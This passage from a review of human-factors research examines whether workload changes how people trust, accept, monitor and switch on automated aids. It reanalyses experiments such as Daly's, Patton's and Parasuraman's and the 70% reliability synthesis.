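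Daly raised the load by increasing the number of friendly and enemy resources about 2.5 times, so the extra work was in the task the software helped with. In the low-load groups, 90% of participants said their load was low, and in the high-load groups, 85% said it was high.

Half the participants also read that a cyberattack had made the recommendations about 15% less reliable. This was not true, and the software worked normally for everyone. The table gives the average share of recommendations that each group accepted.

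| What participants read | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| All systems working | 82% | 84% |
| Recommendations compromised | 42% | 62% |

Among participants who had read about the attack, those with the high load accepted 20 percentage points more of the recommendations. That estimate is imprecise because each group had only ten people, and Daly's analysis implies a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 37 points. Among participants who had not read about the attack, the difference was only 2 points, perhaps because they were accepting most recommendations anyway.

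Daly concluded that busy people use automation more even when they have come to distrust it. His data support a general effect of load more firmly than a special effect on distrusted aids. Averaged over both briefings, load significantly raised acceptance, by about 11 points. But a test of whether load mattered more after the warning, calculated from his group averages, just misses statistical significance (p is about .055).

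Greater trust can't explain the increase. On a six-point scale, participants who had read the warning rated their trust at 3.5 under low load and 3.4 under high load. Across all 40 participants, trust and acceptance correlated at .68, far above the average of .15 in Patton's review. The warning probably accounts for much of that correlation, since it lowered both.

Lack of time is a more likely explanation, but the acceptance rates don't show exactly how it affected participants. If the number of recommendations also rose 2.5 times, from 100 to 250, participants who had read the warning would have left 58 unaccepted under low load and about 96 under high load, where their acceptance rate was 62%. They may have directed more planes by hand when they were busy, or they may just have missed more recommendations, which they had a limited time to accept. If many recommendations lapsed, the acceptance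 rate understates how willing busy participants were to follow the software.

### A harder task can change agreement by itself

People may agree with an aid more often because they have become less critical of it, or because the task has become too hard for them to tell when the aid is wrong. In a hypothetical example, an inspector checks X-ray images of welds, half of which are cracked. An aid is right 80% of the time for both cracked and sound welds, and its errors are independent of the inspector's.

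The aid is four times as likely to be right as wrong, so an inspector who makes the best use of both judgements should overrule it only when their own evidence favours the other answer by more than four to one. The table shows what happens when the images become blurred but the aid stays just as accurate, and also shows an inspector with the same eyesight who ignores the aid.

| | Clear images | Blurred images |
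|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the aid | 84% | 69% |
| Combines both judgements: agrees with the aid | 84% | 94% |
| Combines both judgements: agrees when the aid is wrong | 38% | 81% |
| Ignores the aid: agrees with it | 70% | 61% |
| Ignores the aid: agrees when it is wrong | 16% | 31% |

The first inspector uses the same four-to-one rule throughout, but blurred images rarely provide strong enough evidence to overrule the aid. This inspector therefore accepts more than twice as many of the aid's errors when the images are blurred, and an experimenter might conclude that the harder task had made them complacent. The inspector who ignores the aid agrees with it less often overall when the images are blurred, because more of their own answers are close to guesses, but they give the same wrong answer as the aid more often.

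Agreement can therefore rise or fall as a task gets harder, even if nobody changes how they treat the aid. This could explain some of the contradictory results in the literature, but each experiment would have to be checked closely. To find out whether people have become more willing to follow an aid, an experimenter needs to measure how accurate they are without it at each level of difficulty. If agreement rises by more than the loss of accuracy can explain, people have probably begun to demand stronger evidence before they overrule the aid. Daly had no group that worked without recommendations, so his experiment can't show whether this happened.

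A concurrent task can also weaken a person's evidence, because an inspector who glances at an image for half a second sees less than one who studies it. The inspector partly chose this weaker evidence by spending time on the other task. An inspector who only glances at an image because the aid will probably catch a crack is already relying on the aid.

### A second task that needs the eyes

Several experiments with a concurrent task use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simple flight simulation developed at NASA. Participants use a joystick to keep a drifting target inside a square while watching four engine gauges with the help of a warning light. Experimenters raise the workload by making the target harder to control, but leave the gauges and the light unchanged. Yusuke Yamani, a psychologist at Old Dominion University, co-authored all four of these experiments discussed here, so they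 aren't independent tests.

Karpinsky, Chancey and colleagues (2018) used this set-up in *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace*, where they found the drop in trust and monitoring mentioned earlier. In their first experiment, the drop in trust statistically accounted for some of the drop in monitoring, but their second experiment didn't replicate that link.

The link is also odd, because people who trust an aid less usually watch it more. Busy participants who distrusted the light may have partly given up on the gauges and concentrated on the tracking. An eye tracker can't distinguish this from confident reliance, because in both cases the person stops looking at the gauges.

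Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019) wondered whether participants had neglected the gauges because doing badly had no consequences. For *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, they ran a similar experiment with 40 people and told half of them that they would have to repeat it if they performed poorly. In each 20-minute session, the light gave 14 genuine alarms and 6 false ones. It never missed a fault, so participants never needed to check the gauges when it gave no alarm.

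The title suggests a clearer result than the experiment provides. Under the threat of a repeat, participants' average rating of the light's performance rose from 45.2 with easy tracking to 48.5 with hard tracking. Without the threat, it fell from 46.3 to 42.8. Sato and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, and called a ratio above 3 substantial evidence. The ratio was 4.6 for a difference between the two groups in how load affected trust, but only 1.9 for the rise and 0.75 for the fall. So load probably affected trust differently in the two groups, but the evidence that it raised trust in either is weak.

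Participants also rated the easier and harder tracking as similarly demanding. Average workload ratings were 49.8 and 51.7 on a scale from 6 to 126, and the evidence favoured no difference. Sato and colleagues suggest that the tracking may have required more manual effort than attention. The harder tracking did have a small effect on eye movements, as participants who looked at the gauges were a little more likely to look straight back at the tracking.

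There was little sign that load changed how participants followed the light. They answered genuine alarms equally fast under both loads. After a false alarm, they were supposed to reset the light without adjusting a gauge, so following alarms without checking would have led to more errors. The error rate didn't rise with load. But participants felt only a small difference in workload, so this result is weak evidence of what people do when they are overloaded.

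*Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust* (Sato, Islam and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment that added a third task and gave each participant a target score for the tracking. For half of the 40 participants, the target was better than their practice score, to make them concentrate on tracking. The rest had a target worse than their practice score, to free some attention for the other tasks. Trust in the light fell under high load only among those with the easier target. The researchers had expected it to fall only among those who concentrated on tracking, because they would see less of what the light was doing.

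A possible reason is that people with more attention to spare noticed more of the false alarms, but that doesn't explain why the fall appeared only under high load. In Sato, Jackson and Yamani (2024), *Number of interrupting events influences response time in multitasking*, the number of interruptions affected how quickly people responded but not how much they trusted the automation.

### Looking less and responding more slowly

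In Zhang and Yang's study, which Patton reviews, people with heavier workloads also looked at the automated task less but didn't rely on the automation more. This could happen if the checks they skipped would rarely have changed their decisions.

Checking less still matters when the automation makes mistakes. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, a 2019 study with 96 participants, people monitored three automated displays and caught fewer of the automation's failures under high workload. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. This is understandable, since a missed event, unlike a false alarm, does nothing to draw a busy person's attention.

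People may also stop checking because they forget that they can, rather than because they have weighed the value of checking. Daly describes an earlier military simulation by Fields in which participants could contact another source to verify suspicious information. Some said afterwards that they had been too busy to do so or had forgotten about the option. Fields didn't vary their workload, so these comments only hint that being busy reduces checking.

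Response times are harder to interpret. A person could be slow to respond to an alarm because they doubted it and looked at the gauges first, or because they believed it but needed a moment to leave another task. A concurrent task makes the second explanation more likely, so slower responses under load aren't good evidence that people rely less on an aid.

### Alarms and silences

According to Patton, higher load raised compliance but not narrow reliance in Chien and colleagues' study. A higher proportion of genuine events in the busier periods would explain this better than a general tendency for busy people to depend on automation.

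The carburettor light from earlier sections shows why. When ice is present on 5% of occasions, 32% of the light's alarms are genuine, and ice is present during 1 silence in 172. If ice were present on 20% of occasions, 69% of alarms would be genuine, but ice would be present during 1 silence in 37. The pilot should then comply more with the alarms and rely less on the silences, even though the light works exactly as before. It is only a guess that this happened in Chien and colleagues' experiment, but raising workload by adding aircraft or faults risks the same effect.

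Extra work on a concurrent task should have nearly the opposite effect. Investigating an alarm takes time away from the other task, while leaving a silent system alone takes none. A busy person therefore has a reason to check less during silences, and either to ignore more alarms or to act on them without investigating. The studies in which people looked less at the automated task fit the prediction about silences. Ignoring alarms would lower compliance and acting on them without investigating would raise it, so compliance could rise or fall depending on how long it takes to act on an alarm compared with checking it.

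### Which task, or which measure?

An appealing explanation for the mixed results is that load on the aided task affects people differently from load on a concurrent task. When the aided task gets harder, people can do less without the aid, so its advice becomes more useful. A harder concurrent task mainly leaves them less time to check the aid or respond to it. The next table sorts the better-documented results by which task was made harder.

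| Study | Where the extra load fell | What researchers measured | Result under higher load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daly | Aided task | Share of recommendations accepted | Rose by 20 points after a warning and 2 without one |
| Karpinsky and colleagues | Concurrent task | Looking at the gauges | Fell |
| Sato and colleagues, 2019 | Concurrent task | Time spent looking at the gauges | No clear change |
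| Sato and colleagues, 2019 | Concurrent task | Speed of response to genuine alarms | No change |
| Sato and colleagues, 2019 | Concurrent task | Errors after false alarms | No change |

Agreement with the aid clearly rose only in the experiment that made the aided task busier. That was also the only experiment in the table that counted how often people accepted advice. The others measured looking, speed and errors, so the difference in results could come from what was measured rather than which task was made busier. Daly's participants could save several clicks by accepting a recommendation, whereas Sato and colleagues' participants had to respond to every alarm, whether or not they believed it, which left them much less room to show that they were relying on the aid more.

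Patton's comparison doesn't resolve this, because two of her three usable workload studies loaded a concurrent task, only one loaded the aided task, and she reports the direction of the effects but not their size. To separate the explanations, an experiment would need one aid, one measure of agreement and a group without the aid. It would have to raise the load on each task separately, by amounts that people rate as equally demanding. In the weld example, the experimenter could blur the images for some inspectors and give others a second job. If both groups lost the same amount of accuracy without the aid but only the inspectors with blurred images agreed with it more, the source of the load would matter in its own right. If agreement rose equally in both groups, the lost accuracy would be enough to explain the rise.

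## Do busier people switch on an aid they could leave off?

A busy person may not get round to switching on an optional aid. Experiments in the 1990s found that people were no more likely to switch one on when their work got harder. Later experiments found some increase, but mainly when the task the aid could do became much harder.

### The early null results

One of these null results came from Riley's experiments with students and pilots, who could do a computer task themselves or leave it to automation. Patton objects that Riley changed many things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. She also cites his work to support the point that people struggle to decide about automation when they can't tell whether it has failed. If a harder task encourages people to use automation only while it is visibly working, the effect will look weaker in sessions that mix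 working and faulty automation.

The large individual differences that Parasuraman and Riley stress could also hide an effect of workload. If a heavier workload led ten people to switch the automation on and another ten to switch it off, the group's average use wouldn't change.

Patton also cites a 2003 study by de Vries and colleagues, in which people planned routes with an aid they could choose to use. Those who planned badly by hand were no more likely to choose the aid than those who planned well. But this compares weaker and stronger planners, so it doesn't show how any of them would respond if their own work became harder.

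*Performance, Workload, And Fatigue Changes Associated with Automation* (Harris, Hancock and colleagues, 1995) reports the other early experiment on difficulty. Participants did a tracking task while managing resources and monitoring several displays, and a computer could take over the tracking. When the computer did the tracking, participants managed resources better and monitored the displays more accurately but more slowly. They also reported a lower workload.

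When participants with seven hours of training could choose between manual and automatic tracking, they switched between the two and did better than when they had to stay in either one. This is consistent with Kirlik's model, in which switching can beat both fixed modes if it is quick enough.

That makes optional automation look useful, but it doesn't show that people switched it on because they were busy. According to Patton, difficulty had no effect on use in this study, but only ten people took part. Even if all ten worked at both levels of difficulty, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average change were about as large as the standard deviation of the individual changes. If that standard deviation were 30 percentage points of automated time, for example, the average would have to rise by about 30 points, so the null result is weak evidence against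 smaller effects.

### A harder second task

Patton's first experiment was much larger, recruiting 155 students for the warehouse simulation described earlier and excluding five. A truck on one side of the screen took 19 to 29 seconds to fill, and the student then had three seconds to dispatch it. On the other side, the student had four seconds to match each package code to one of four options. The wrong options used letters that looked different from those in the code in the easy version, such as "XTKL" for "COPQ", and similar letters in the hard version.

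The optional aid was a large red "DISPATCH" sign that appeared over a full truck. It was right for 13 of every 15 trucks, with one miss and one false alarm. Students tried each version of the task with and without the sign, then chose whether to have it for another block.

The harder codes reduced correct matches from 93% to 81% and trucks dispatched on time from 63% to 57%. Students' average workload rating rose from 3.33 to 3.55 on a five-point scale. But 60% of students chose the sign in the hard version and 55% in the easy one, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .26).

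Patton's test statistic implies that 50 students chose differently in the two versions. Of these, 29 had the sign on only when the codes were hard and 21 only when they were easy. These counts give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of load from about −4 to +15 percentage points. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

The extra load also made little difference to the task that the sign helped with. The share of trucks dispatched at the right time fell from 63% to 57%, a difference of less than one truck in a block of 15. Students who noticed that the codes were harder might reasonably have concluded that they needed no more help with the trucks than before.

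### More ships to watch

In her second experiment, Patton made the aided task itself harder. She analysed data from 50 people, recruited online, who steered a ship around a screen with 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships. One of these was hostile, and either hunted the participant's ship or shadowed it by copying its movements. Participants could make up to 35 moves before saying which ship was hostile and whether it was hunting or shadowing.

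The aid highlighted suspicious ships in yellow or red. Participants first worked without it and then with it. In each of the last eight trials, the aid was off at the start, and participants could switch it on at any point up to their sixth move. The table gives Patton's averages.

| Other ships | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid | Gain | Switched the aid on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 54% | 18 points | 52% |
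| 10 | 28% | 39% | 11 points | 55% |
| 15 | 26% | 43% | 17 points | 59% |
| 20 | 16% | 35% | 19 points | 63% |

Use did not differ reliably between the four levels in an overall test (p = .13). Patton then compared only the easiest and hardest levels and found a difference (p = .03). That comparison is weak evidence by itself, since she picked the most extreme of six possible pairs. The steady rise in use across the levels is more convincing, especially because she had predicted a small increase. A test for a steady trend, calculated from her reported results, gives a p of about .02. So load probably raised use, but only by about 11 percentage points when the number of other ships quadrupled.

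Such a small effect could be rational, because the aid improved people's accuracy by about the same amount with 5 ships as with 20. People working alone were right only 16% of the time with 20 ships, but the aid was also worse at that level. By the end of a trial, it had highlighted the hostile ship 89% of the time with 5 ships and 62% with 20. Someone who switched it on whenever the expected gain in accuracy justified the effort would have had little reason to use it more with 20 ships, unless they also wanted to save themselves the work of watching so many.

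Leaving the aid off at all does look like a mistake, because switching it on took very little effort and it helped at every level. Some people never used it. How often participants used the aid was unrelated to how accurate they had been without it (the correlation was .007) and not clearly linked to how much it had helped them. They learned after each trial whether their answer was right, but not whether a mistake was theirs or the aid's, so the benefit may have been hard to see.

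### Can harder work be made to feel easier?

In her third experiment, Patton tried to separate how hard the task was from how hard it felt. Everyone worked with 15 ships, but one group had just worked with 2 and the other with 28. She expected 15 ships to seem harder after 2 than after 28. If so, and if people respond to how hard a task feels, the group that started with 2 should use the aid more.

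The method didn't work. There had been signs of the opposite pattern in a pilot study with 30 people. In the main experiment, with 86 people analysed, the two groups gave 15 ships similar difficulty ratings (3.97 and 4.15 out of 5, p = .36) and used the aid at similar rates (73% and 80%, p = .20). The experiment therefore can't show whether changing only how hard a task feels would change how often people use the aid.

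Patton cites a 2010 study by Schwark and colleagues that had more success with an aid that was always on. Schwark and colleagues told people that some trials would be difficult, regardless of how difficult they actually were, and people agreed with the aid more on those trials. But the researchers didn't check whether people found those trials harder, and people may have taken the warning as a hint to follow the aid.

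The number of ships, however, had a large effect in Patton's experiment. People switched the aid on in 45% of trials with 2 ships, 78% with 15 and 83% with 28. The increase from 2 to 15 was clear (p < .001), while the increase from 15 to 28 could easily be chance (p = .38). Different groups made choices with 2 and with 28 ships, but the first increase also appeared within one group, whose members switched the aid on in 45% of trials with 2 ships and then in 73% with 15.

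People's average difficulty ratings followed the same pattern, with a jump from 2.37 to 4.06 and then a small rise to 4.29. But individuals who gave higher ratings weren't more likely to use the aid. These results may be compatible, because one person's 3 may mean the same as another's 4. In that case, we could tell from the ratings that almost everyone found 15 ships harder than 2, but not who found them hardest.

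Patton also considered accuracy after subtracting what people would get by guessing. With 2 ships, guessing the ship and its behaviour would be right a quarter of the time, so 74% accuracy was about 50 points above chance. With 15 ships, 56% accuracy was about 52 points above chance. By that measure the task got no harder, yet people used the aid far more. That may still be reasonable, because someone deciding whether they need help should care how often they will be wrong, regardless of how much of their success comes from luck.

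### Was it the task or the size of the change?

Patton concludes that load on the aided task affects whether people switch on the aid, but load on a concurrent task doesn't. This is plausible, because help in finding a hostile ship is obviously useful when 15 ships are moving, while hard package codes have no obvious connection with full trucks.

But the experiments also differed in how much busier people felt. Patton used the same five-point workload scale in the first and third, so their workload ratings are comparable. The table shows the change in each average as the work became harder. It gives the change in self-confidence as a share of the scale's full range, because the first experiment measured it on a ten-point scale and the third on a five-point one.

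| What became harder | Rated workload | Self-confidence | Use of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package codes, easy to hard | +0.22 | −2% | +5 points |
| Ships, 2 to 15 | +0.56 | −24% | +33 points |
| Ships, 15 to 28 | +0.08 | −5% | +5 points |

Use of the aid rose a lot only in the one case where workload and self-confidence also changed a lot. Going from 15 to 28 ships made the aided task harder, but use barely changed, as in the warehouse. This may be partly because most people were already using the aid with 15 ships, but the comparison still makes it risky to attribute the difference between the experiments to which task became harder. A concurrent task that badly disrupted the truck dispatching might also have raised use.

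### Army pilots and prompts

All of Patton's participants were novices. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each pilot completed four trials of about five minutes on a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, which had them track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications at the same time.

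Pilots could turn on automation for any task, either unprompted, which the researchers call delegation, or after a prompt that appeared when performance on the task dipped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

Neither reliability nor the load condition predicted how much pilots used the automation. The load comparison is a weak test, because both conditions mixed easy and hard periods. The difficulty levels ran 3-9-6-9-3 in one condition and 9-3-9-6-9 in the other. If the periods were equally long, the average level was 6 in the first and 7.2 in the second. Even if pilots had switched the automation on in every hard period and off in every easy one, their totals for the two conditions would have been fairly close. Comparing the hard periods with the easy ones would have been a better test.

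Another analysis did link higher workload to following prompts. Pilots periodically rated their workload during the trials, and their ratings averaged 20.8 where they followed prompts and 15.9 where they didn't. The evidence for this link was strong in the main analysis (p < .001) and weaker with a second method meant for outcomes that vary little (p = .036).

Ranes and colleagues suggest that overloaded pilots accepted prompts as a practical way to save attention. That may be right, but they found only a correlation. Prompts appeared when a pilot was already doing badly, so the pilots who followed them may have been reacting to their falling scores. Engaging and watching the automation could also have raised their workload. To find out whether load makes pilots accept prompts, an experimenter would have to show the same prompts at low and high load, regardless of the pilot's performance.

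Unprompted use depended heavily on the kind of task. Across all trials, the pilots had a total of 68 opportunities to delegate each task. They delegated resource management in 87% of them and tracking in 75%, but communications in only 37% and system monitoring in 35%. Ranes and colleagues point out that the two tasks delegated most often need continuous attention. Going by Kirlik's model, this may matter because engaging automation once can save a lot of tracking, whereas a radio call may be over almost as soon as the pilot has engaged the aid.

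Pilots also used automation for longer overall when they turned it on without being prompted. Ranes and colleagues take this as a sign that people stick with automation they have chosen themselves. A simpler possibility is that prompts came only after performance had dipped, which left less of the trial in which to use the automation.

Among the Army pilots, greater use of the automation was associated with higher task scores but not with lower workload ratings. Harris and colleagues had found lower ratings when a computer did the tracking, but the experimenters decided whether tracking was automated in at least part of that comparison. The Army pilots chose for themselves, so those who were struggling may have used the automation more, which would hide any relief it gave them. Or the pilots may have kept watching the automation closely, which could have offset the relief. If automation doesn't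 reduce workload, a pilot who wants a lighter workload has less reason to switch it on.

### Why might busy people leave an aid off?

Patton's main explanation for the warehouse result is that students saw no greater need for help, because their self-confidence barely fell when their performance did. Other research makes this believable. She cites a 2009 experiment by Horrey and colleagues in which drivers performed worse when given a second task but rated driving as no more difficult. *Perceptions of Difficulty in an Automation-Supported Task* (2025) also mentions misjudged difficulty as a possible reason people make poor choices about whether to switch on automation.

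In the warehouse, though, students had little to notice, since their dispatching barely got worse. When the number of ships rose from 2 to 15 and performance fell more sharply, people became less self-confident and used the aid more. Their self-confidence still wasn't very accurate, correlating at .34 with their unaided performance.

Self-confidence doesn't seem to explain the whole effect of load either. When Patton put self-confidence and the number of ships into one statistical model, the number of ships still predicted use of the aid. According to the model, 13 extra ships would roughly double the odds that someone with a given level of self-confidence switched it on. People may have wanted to avoid the effort of watching so many ships, even if they thought they could manage. It's also possible that the single question used to measure self-confidence missed some self-doubt, and that the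 number of ships partly stands in for it.

What people compare themselves with may also matter. *Navigating Task Delegation in Human-Automation Teams* (2025) draws on people's tendency to think they are better than average at easy tasks and worse than average at hard ones. If people compare themselves with an aid in the same way, a harder task could make the aid look relatively better even when they overestimate their own score. But they would have to believe that difficulty lowers their own performance more than the aid's, and in the ship task it lowered both.

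The effort of deciding to use an aid and switching it on is a poor explanation for Patton's small effects. Her students made their choice between blocks, when they had no trucks or packages to handle, and it then held for the whole block. In the ship task, the other ships moved only when the participant did, so people could take their time. Her experiments therefore show what people do when they can decide calmly, but provide little evidence about what they do when they have to notice that they need help, remember that an aid exists and switch it on while other work piles up.

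Effort better explains some of the other findings, such as how rarely the Army pilots delegated communications. A prompt also saves a busy person from having to notice and remember, which would fit the link between workload and accepting prompts. According to Patton, the trained participants in Harris and colleagues' study switched more often than newcomers, partly because switching had become mentally easier for them. If effort does discourage people from switching on an aid, a higher workload will increase use less in real work than in an experiment where people choose during a pause, and might even reduce it.

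Habit could also keep people's use of an aid steady when workload changes. Patton cites a 2016 study by Chavaillaz and colleagues in which people tended to pick one level of automation and keep to it, and their workload ratings were unrelated to the level they chose. About two-thirds of the students in her own warehouse study made the same choice at both levels of difficulty. That could be habit, or it could reflect a settled and sensible view of whether the sign helped.

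The order in which students tried the two modes had a bigger effect than load did. Those who worked by hand first and then with the sign chose it 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who tried the modes in the opposite order (p = .04). Patton suggests that starting by hand made the benefit of the sign more obvious. But the students who started by hand had also used the sign just before they chose, while the others had just worked without it. Both groups may have tended to stay with the mode they had just used. She could separate these explanations by having some students work by hand, then with the sign, then by hand again before choosing. If they chose the sign less often than students who had just used it, that would point to habit.

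## Does workload make people ignore how reliable an aid is?

The strong claim about workload is that busy people stop distinguishing good aids from bad ones, rather than just relying more on both.

The table uses invented figures for how often people follow three aids. It shows one pattern under light load and three ways a heavy load could change it.

| Aid's reliability | Light load | Heavy load, equal rise | Heavy load, weaker link | Heavy load, stronger link |
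|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 40% |
| 75% | 50% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 90% | 70% | 85% | 70% | 90% |

Average reliance rises from 50% to 65% in all three cases. An experimenter who tested only the 75% aid would get the same result each time and couldn't tell which change had happened. One who varied reliability only under heavy load might find a 10-point gap in reliance between the best and worst aids, but wouldn't know whether the gap under light load was 40 points or 10.

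Few experiments have varied both load and reliability, and none of those described here shows busy people ignoring reliability altogether. Daly's comes closest. His warning about a cyberattack lowered acceptance by 40 percentage points under low load but by only 22 under high load. That difference could be chance, and because the warning was false, only people's beliefs about reliability varied. The Army pilots were indifferent to reliability, but their two load conditions were too similar to show whether workload was the reason.

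### Catching failures with one task or several

The best-known experiments on this question are in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any malfunctions it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

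After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose automation varied. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference. (These are probably the results that Dzindolet and colleagues cite on the effect of extra tasks.)

This result is weaker evidence against the strong claim than it first appears. The automation's reliability made a difference only for people who had several tasks, but people with nothing else to do could watch the systems all the time. Someone who checks everything will catch most failures whether the aid is good or bad, so the lack of an effect doesn't mean these people hadn't noticed how reliable the automation was.

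The main comparison was also between aids with steady and changing reliability, not between good and poor aids. People may have kept checking the changing aid because its reliability sometimes dropped. The result is good evidence that busy people can stop watching an aid that behaves consistently, but it doesn't show whether they watch a consistently poor aid as little as a consistently good one.

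### What busy people do with a poor aid

In some experiments, everyone has several tasks and only the quality of the aid varies. These experiments can show whether busy people follow a poor aid blindly, but not the effect of workload itself.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to report when the gauge left a permitted range, which changed every 30 seconds. The gauge left the range in 40 of the 80 trials.

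One group worked without help, and the others heard a synthesized voice when an aid detected a failure. One aid was perfect. A second caught all 40 failures but also gave false alarms in 32 of the 40 normal trials. A third never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the failures. Both imperfect aids were therefore right in 48 of the 80 trials, or 60%. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

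| | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with correct alarms | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with correct silences | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreed with the aid when it was wrong | – | 35% | 5% |
| Average response time after a correct alarm | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

These rates imply that students were right in about 82% of trials with the false-alarm aid and about 89% with the aid that missed failures. Following either aid every time would have made them right in only 60%. Even though they were busy, they overruled a poor aid most of the time when it was wrong. They also adapted to the type of error their aid made. Those whose aid gave no false alarms complied quickly with every alarm, but were less willing to rely on the aid when it gave no alarm.

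Poor aids still did harm, partly by drawing attention away from the tracking. In the seconds before any alarm or failure, the average tracking error was 98 with the perfect aid, 131 with no aid, 182 with the aid that missed failures and 243 with the false-alarm aid. (The report's text swaps the first two figures, which contradicts its conclusion that the perfect aid helped.) Each group had only about eight students, and the difference between the two poor aids could be due to chance.

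The false-alarm aid never missed a failure, so those students could have ignored the gauge until they heard the voice. Instead, they seem to have kept checking it. Dixon and colleagues suggest that frequent false alarms may make an aid seem generally unreliable, so people also stop trusting it when it is silent. Students may also have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm. That would be sensible, because an alarm came in nine trials out of ten and was wrong almost half the time. But it doesn't seem to have helped them decide faster, since they took about four times as long to respond to correct alarms as students with the perfect aid did.

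Patton appears to cite this experiment, in its 2007 journal version, as evidence that people depend more on an aid when their tasks get harder. But all the students did the same two tasks, so the comparison between aids provides no direct evidence for that.

Earlier experiments also suggested that busy people respond to an aid's errors, although they may become too suspicious of the wrong part of its output. In Dixon and Wickens's *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, participants flew a simulated unmanned aircraft, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems. According to Dixon and colleagues, more misses reduced only narrow reliance, while more false alarms seemed to reduce both compliance and narrow reliance. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked people's eyes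 during a similar task and found that frequent false alarms drew attention towards the system gauges and away from other work.

### Where the 70% estimate comes from

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments to estimate how reliable an aid must be before people do better with it than without it. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), they included only experiments that compared people using an imperfect aid with people working without one. Both groups had to have access to the same raw information, and those with the aid had to know that it could make mistakes.

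Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons, usually giving 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2 because the aid was significantly better or worse than another aid that itself differed from no aid. They fitted a straight line relating the scores to reliability, and it crossed zero at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%). By this estimate, people are more likely to lose than gain from an aid that is less than about 70% reliable.

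The scores discard a lot of information. A large effect in a small experiment can score 0, while a tiny effect in a large one scores 1. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with effect sizes, dividing the difference between average performance with and without the aid by the standard deviation of performance. They had 34 comparisons from 12 studies, nine of which Wickens and Dixon had also used. Their fitted line was

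$$d = 7.11\,r - 4.64$$

where $d$ is the effect size and $r$ is the aid's reliability. It crosses zero at 65%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only 24% of the variance in the effect sizes.

The estimate also depends heavily on the unmanned aircraft study and the gauge study described above, which produced all nine negative effects in the new analysis. Rein and colleagues point out that the other ten studies alone would give no crossover point within the range of aids tested. The original synthesis had slightly more support, since by their count five of its 16 studies found a significant negative effect.

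A universal reliability threshold is also doubtful in principle. Under the expected-value criterion, an aid that is right 60% of the time may be worth following for someone who would be right only 40% of the time without it. An aid's measured reliability also depends on which cases are counted. Rein and colleagues evaluated software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. The software met their 65% threshold when they counted all the pairs of aircraft it had correctly left alone as correct responses, but fell short when they counted none of them.

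### Do poor aids do more harm to busy people?

Wickens and Colcombe cite the synthesis to support the idea that people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. Wickens and Dixon also found that people compensated for poor aids in ways that protected their performance on concurrent tasks. This could mean that busy people let some of an aid's mistakes through to avoid taking time from other work.

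But people can do worse with an aid than without one either because they accept its mistakes or because they spend so much attention doubting it that their other work suffers. In the gauge experiment, students with the false-alarm aid did some of both. We therefore can't tell from the 70% estimate how often people follow poor aids, let alone whether they do so more when busy.

Rein and colleagues list effect sizes and record whether the measured task was the only one people had to do, so their list allows a rough comparison. The table gives the median effect of having an aid, calculated from that list.

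| | Aids 60–71% reliable | Aids at least 75% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Only one task | +2.89 (3 comparisons) | +1.04 (16 comparisons) |
| Several tasks | −0.43 (11 comparisons) | −0.01 (4 comparisons) |

Aids helped people who had only one task, even when the aids weren't very reliable, but poor aids tended to hurt people who had several tasks. This may be because a doubtful alarm takes attention that busy people need elsewhere. If workload mattered only because busy people make more mistakes by hand, even a mediocre aid should be more useful to them.

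The comparison is too crude to settle the question. The three positive results for poor aids with a single task came from only two studies, and most of the negative ones came from one research group. The tasks ranged from artificial visual searches to flying and driving. With a single task, poor aids seem to help more than good ones, presumably because the tasks differed. To show that load itself makes unreliability more harmful, an experiment would need to use the same aids and the same aided task, with and without other work.

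### Answering every alarm

People can also appear indifferent to an aid's reliability because their task gives them no reason to care about it. In Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton's *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, 60 students played a mining game. They earned 3 minerals a second by keeping a mouse pointer inside a moving box. They could earn another 100 by switching to a hidden window and pressing a key when a cart there turned red, but they lost 50 if they pressed it at the wrong time. A tone sounded when the cart was supposed to be ready.

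The researchers compared four versions of the tone. One sounded for 91% of ready carts but also for 15% of carts that weren't ready. The version that sounded least often did so for 67% of ready carts and 3% of the others, and the remaining two were in between. All four had the same sensitivity, meaning they were equally good at distinguishing ready carts from the rest, but some sounded much more often.

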